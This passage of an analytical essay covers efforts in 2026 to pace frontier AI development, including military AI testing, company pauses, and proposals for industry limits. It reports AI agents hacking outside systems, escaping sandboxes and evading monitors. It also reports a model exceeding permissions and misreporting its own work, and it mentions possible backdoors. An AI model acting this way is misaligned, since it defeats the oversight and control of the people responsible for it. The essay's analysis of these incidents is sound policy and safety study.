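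The appeals court's refusal in April to suspend the designation shows how war can weaken the courts as an outside check. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Courts often defer to the government in wartime. If they do so in AI cases, developers and independent experts will find it hardest to challenge a deployment when the pressure to rush is greatest.

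### Reasons to expect careful testing

Commanders have their own strong reasons to want reliable systems. A weapon that attacks the wrong target can kill their own troops and reveal their position. An unpredictable agent also makes operations harder to plan. An armed force suffers many of the consequences of a faulty system itself, unlike a company whose faulty product harms strangers. Soldiers who don't trust a system may refuse to use it.

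The department's Directive 3000.09 also covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. Applied strictly, that requirement would slow monthly model updates considerably.

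The directive's January 2023 version was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in its agreement with the department. But the directive is department policy, so a secretary can change it without asking Congress, and the deputy secretary can already waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Hegseth's memorandum orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, though it does not mention the directive. The Barrier Removal Board's power over non-statutory requirements could in principle extend to the directive's tests.

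The directive covers weapons but not the models that analyse intelligence or draft plans, even though a commander may act on the models' mistakes. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an AI agent that breaks into computers, although cyber agents caused the most serious known incidents of 2026.

Classified testing may be stricter than outsiders can see, and the California record gives some support for this. Before the department approves a new version of Claude, its staff and cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The department can also use real operational material that no developer has, which might make its tests harder for a model to recognise as tests.

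But the department's argument against Anthropic makes these tests hard to trust. Michael warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that new data might degrade it. Lin noted that the record contained no explanation of why testing each model before deployment would miss such problems. If the department's tests are good enough to approve a new model within 30 days, they should catch at least some unwanted changes by a supplier. If they aren't good enough, they would miss misalignment for the same reason.

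Outsiders can't settle this because they can't see classified tests, whether good or bad. The government could let cleared outside evaluators examine the tests and report only whether the tests met a public standard. That would keep the details secret and still give Congress more than the department's word.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries twice shot down allied aircraft. The Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire automatically. On 23 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the equipment meant to identify the aircraft as friendly had not worked.

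According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), American crews began within days to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing required a further human step. On 2 April a battery detected what seemed to be an incoming missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

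The two shootings were only ten days apart. The army made its first correction quickly, but that correction left the cause in place and depended on everyone understanding how two settings worked together. In peacetime the army could have stopped using the system while it investigated, but its troops in Iraq still faced real missiles, so it had to attempt the repair while the system was in use.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, the batteries engaged only nine missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board also found that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war; nobody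 had made a lasting repair, despite having years to do so.

The Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, so it could not have concealed an aim or recognised a test. A modern model might be able to do both, which would make it harder to correct. The example also supports part of the opposing case, because the military did investigate and the board recommended giving operators more control. But most of that learning came after the major fighting had ended.

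### What is known about China

The American argument for speed depends on beliefs about China. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They warn that it may start racing if it comes to believe the United States is racing. This evidence concerns the most advanced AI, so China could still be adopting ordinary military AI quickly.

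The Chinese armed forces openly plan to rely on AI. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as evolving towards "intelligentized warfare", which uses AI throughout. In a 2021 paper for the United Nations, China called for people to remain in control of weapons that use AI, and in November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Public sources contain far less information about practice, including how Chinese forces test AI systems, who can stop a deployment, and how often systems fail.

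Some Chinese experts share American worries about reliability. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, examines dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI. In them, officers, defence researchers and others doubt that current systems are trustworthy enough for some uses, and complain of poor data and inadequate testing. The articles are evidence of concern among people who may influence policy, though writers can also stress a weakness to win funding for their research.

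Chinese commanders may therefore be moving cautiously for the same reasons as their American counterparts, or they may be secretly cutting tests short. US planners who can't tell which may assume that tests are being cut short, and Chinese planners can now read an American memorandum that puts speed ahead of perfect alignment. Each side could then reduce its testing time to keep up with a rival that has not reduced its own. The AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 could lower that risk if they used it to exchange information about how they test, which they could do without revealing details of the weapons themselves.

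## Whether warnings have led to slower development

The argument that gradual warnings leave time to correct misalignment depends on someone acting on them. After their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work, and the leaders of both companies asked for limits on the whole industry. How much this added to the margin for correction depends on what they stopped, what they continued, and for how long.

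### OpenAI's August pause

Right after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on its research computers in jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one and restarted those it judged safe. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted.

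OpenAI told the White House on 7 August that it would delay its next model, Astra. It gave two reasons: the attack, and early evidence that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's own rules call Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such abilities. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after telling the White House. It had not published a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time the delay added.

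The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. On a fixed budget, OpenAI would be able to do about a sixth less of this work, equivalent to losing two months a year. It can avoid the loss by buying more computers, but a less careful rival would not have that expense.

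The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic announced a pause of its own on 31 August, after two incidents it had reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the training of unreleased models. Anthropic's own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a narrower pause. The company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error.

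The pause had no obvious effect on product releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, though it may have finished the risky part of their training before the pause began. The more lasting changes were in security. Anthropic had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all. It cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that automatically ends a task if the model seems to be trying to escape.

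Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the two companies' pauses a good first step. He told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI stopped work again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the trigger to 2 September, but OpenAI's own report gives 20 September, which is 11 days before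 1 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and barred internet access for frontier training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while evading its monitors.

The eleven-day pause was about an eighth as long as the twelve-week correction cycle in earlier examples. Eleven days may be long enough to patch software and close network connections, but it is very little time to find out why a model tries to escape and train it not to. So the pause probably improved containment more than alignment.

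The evidence that OpenAI had repaired its containment came partly from OpenAI itself. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

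On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi.

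This is a clear example of correction working before release. OpenAI's tests revealed the faults, researchers raised them, and the company cancelled a launch. But the decision was easier than some later ones may be, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month earlier, and customers would have noticed an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. Altman attributed the decision to the normal course of business. OpenAI said it hoped to train future models from the same base, and by late November it had continued the series with GPT-6.2 Astra.

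### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by January. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

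Smaller-scale research continued. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that this research would make up some, but by no means all, of the delay. But Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

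Anthropic also introduced a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the rule as experimental. Safety work is exempt, which makes sense if the aim is to let safety research catch up. But a misaligned agent working on safety could still misuse its access, so the rule doesn't guarantee 14 days of testing before consequential deployment.

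| Step | What stopped | What continued | How long | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks; largest planned run on hold until 28 August | METR and Redwood reviewed the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Riskier training environments, external cyber evaluations | Other training | Several weeks | METR was to review the incidents |
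| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days | METR and Redwood had not verified repairs by 22 October |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Plans to train new models from the same base | For good, for this version | Anyone can see that it is not on sale; the test results are OpenAI's |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | Possible for embedded evaluators |
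| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Capabilities research with a newly trained frontier model | Safety work with that model | 14 days per model | Possible for embedded evaluators |

### What six weeks can restore

Suppose that progress that used to take 24 weeks now takes 12, roughly the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic. Developers then have 12 fewer weeks to find and fix faults. A six-week delay would restore half of that lost time.

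It restores less if research continues. If a fraction *r* of normal progress goes on during the delay, the share of the lost time restored is

6(1 − *r*) / 12.

With *r* at one-third, the delay holds progress back by only four weeks and restores a third of the loss. Over two such stretches of progress, developers lose 24 weeks, and a single six-week delay restores only a quarter of that, even if progress stops completely. To restore half each time, Anthropic would have to repeat that complete stop with every generation.

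This calculation includes only time. If the transferred engineers make correction cycles shorter or more reliable, six weeks could be worth more than calculated.

The 14-day wait slows research much less. Suppose each new model makes capabilities research 20% faster than its predecessor did, and a successor finishes training every 12 weeks. Anthropic would then lose 0.2 × 14, or about three days of progress, by going two weeks without the new model. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. On the same assumptions, Anthropic would lose 12 days of progress with a 60-day wait. With a 90-day wait, the successor would finish training before the older model could help with capabilities research. That is close to what Amodei has in mind when he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A 60-day wait would give people about 70% of a twelve-week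 correction cycle to study a model before it helped build the next, and a 90-day wait would give them slightly more than a full cycle.

### Who could check

Readers of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether anyone could tell if Anthropic's delay was real. One suggested that the company might have finished pre-training a generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. This is possible, since Anthropic had finished training a model in September or October. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay after such a public promise.

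Embedded evaluators are meant to be more reliable than depending on insiders to talk. Amodei proposed them in September, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Altman promised to match the commitment. Evaluators could easily confirm that a company had not started pre-training, because a run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks. They would find it much harder to judge how much of the lost progress the company had made up through smaller experiments, because they would need to see the research that companies guard most closely.

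So far, companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised. Thezvi welcomes the commitments but says they fall short of employee-like access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. METR's access to interviews and data was similarly limited in its study of Anthropic. But limited access is still useful. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found a way around the monitoring that outsiders could not have discovered from the released models.

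### Calls for common limits

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, so that it could be slowed later if necessary. They did not propose a date or a speed. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

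The OpenAI employee who writes as roon wondered whether the August pauses were a success for the letter. The letter may have encouraged the pauses, but OpenAI says it first stopped work immediately after the incident, and it attributed its later pause to the incident and to Astra's abilities.

Altman backed pacing development in September but stressed that this did not mean stopping. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that he accepted that safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and monitoring have significant costs. It also reports him saying that no competitive pressure in America could justify recklessness. He thought companies should first do what they could on their own and would need governments mostly for international coordination.

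On 22 November Pachocki proposed a way to decide when to hold back. A language model predicts text one token (a short piece of text, such as part of a word) at a time. Its error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The model's log-perplexity is its average error over a large body of unseen text, and a lower value means better predictions.

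OpenAI had seen new abilities appear as this number fell. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing. Below 0.8, models became far better at mathematics and hacking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and a model at 0.69 would give it about 50%.

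Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until monitoring has reached a certain milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He thinks this is urgent because AI could produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and he does not expect safety research to speed up as much. But he has not set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. He also has not said how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

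Perplexity has a serious gap as a measure because it describes pre-training and misses what post-training adds. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years, including its reasoning models. Microsoft's AI chief also objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, since they depend on how each company divides text into tokens and which text it uses. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to address both problems. One METR employee still preferred a limit on perplexity to one on computing power, because much recent progress has come from using the same computing power more efficiently.

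Altman and Brockman took up the proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which society could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold, starting by showing that people could still monitor the model. They write that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

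The two companies differ most on enforcement. Amodei wants a law that would require an agency or licensed auditors to test models and let the regulator block dangerous ones. Altman and Brockman did not say what would happen to a company that broke the standard. Altman called it "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Until someone supplies the details, it is mostly an agreement that limits should exist.

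### Resistance

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. He said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Axios reports that he also said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On this view, the danger is that another country gets ahead, and any delay increases it.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The example shows that a company can hold back without an industry agreement. It is weaker evidence that a company would do so when a delay would benefit the public but not the company.

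Nvidia's best-documented position is its support for open models. It and Microsoft led a July letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed after a short delay and Anthropic did not, according to The AI Daily Brief. The letter did not address the pace of AI development, but protecting open models conflicts with limiting that pace. If a limit exempted open-weight models, developers could exceed it by publishing their weights, and if it covered them, it would restrict models that many companies build on. Nvidia also sells chips to most of the industry and would presumably lose sales if developers trained fewer large models. Anthropic said in the wider debate that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

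Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article openly scornful of Amodei's plan. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had supported that plan in September. The releases show that the warnings did not produce a general halt in new frontier models. They do not prove that Google tested these models less, and it may have trained them months earlier.

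Other critics suspect the motives of those asking for rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to capture its regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules only companies with large legal teams can follow would shut out newcomers. He also says that Amodei does not explain how to keep the regulators themselves in check. This second point is harder to answer, because Amodei would give an agency the power to hold back a company's most valuable product. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, since companies usually pursue that quietly over years and the debate about AI is public.

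Chinese critics see pacing as a way to keep China behind. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate on safety, so Chinese officials have some reason to think an agreement on those terms would preserve the American lead.

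### If only one developer slows down

A more fundamental objection is that a developer that slows down alone loses its lead to less careful ones. Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley illustrated it with rough numbers, supposing that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly but only 60% if a rival does.

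If Anthropic and its rivals are equally likely to reach the most powerful systems first, the overall chance of a good outcome is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70.

If a delay cuts Anthropic's chance of being first to 30% and has no other effect, the overall chance of success falls to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 66%. To offset this, the extra time would have to raise Anthropic's own chance of success from 80% to more than 93%. If every developer slows down instead, the odds of being first stay even, and raising each developer's chance of success by only five points brings the overall chance to 75%.

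The argument holds if the numbers are right, but the company doing the calculation supplies them. If OpenAI also puts itself at 80% and everyone else at 60%, it reaches the same conclusion, and so would any other company that thinks it is the most careful. They would then all keep going, even though they would all prefer a joint slowdown.

On the commercial side of the objection, Willison quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who explains that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. A company loses much less if its competitors all wait too, because they then catch up later. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay, since its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's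 trading is weak evidence, though, and the shares had been volatile since the company went public less than two weeks earlier.

In reply to the objection, Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, but about 70% of a two-month lead over an American rival. The United States could therefore keep its lead through a modest slowdown by all its developers much more easily than any one developer could keep its lead if it stopped alone. But four six-week delays would use up nearly all of a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace.

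American companies might not keep their lead over Chinese ones if they slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil (by training their own models on the outputs) and less advanced algorithms to steal. If half of their progress depended on copying, Chinese companies would gain only about three weeks from a six-week American delay. Amodei also wants to preserve the lead through export controls, and supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Controls may take a long time to work, and a theft of model weights could wipe out a lead at once, so it makes sense that Anthropic is using part of its delay to protect its weights.

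The reply is convincing for a short slowdown that covers all American developers. It is much less convincing for a company acting alone, as supporters of a pause accept. A report summarised by Fudan University proposes that leading developers in several countries stop together, subject to effective verification, and says that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less.

### What governments have agreed to

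Competition law may forbid American companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, but agreeing on standards is different from agreeing to limit the pace of development. A law requiring such a limit would remove the legal problem.

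The White House produced a voluntary agreement instead of a law. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. These promises could make it easier to verify a pause, but a company could keep all of them without slowing development.

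Some states have tried to force OpenAI to act. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order halting ChatGPT's development until third parties approved its guardrails. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Like the rival-developer objection, the reply implies that restraint by one company would be unfair or ineffective, and it leaves open what OpenAI would do if other companies refused.

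After Trump's September summit with Xi, the US announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. It could shorten detection delays in cases like the attack on RubyGems, where the victim did not know which company to warn. Neither government has promised to slow its developers, and Trump said after the summit that the United States was not going to put on the brakes.
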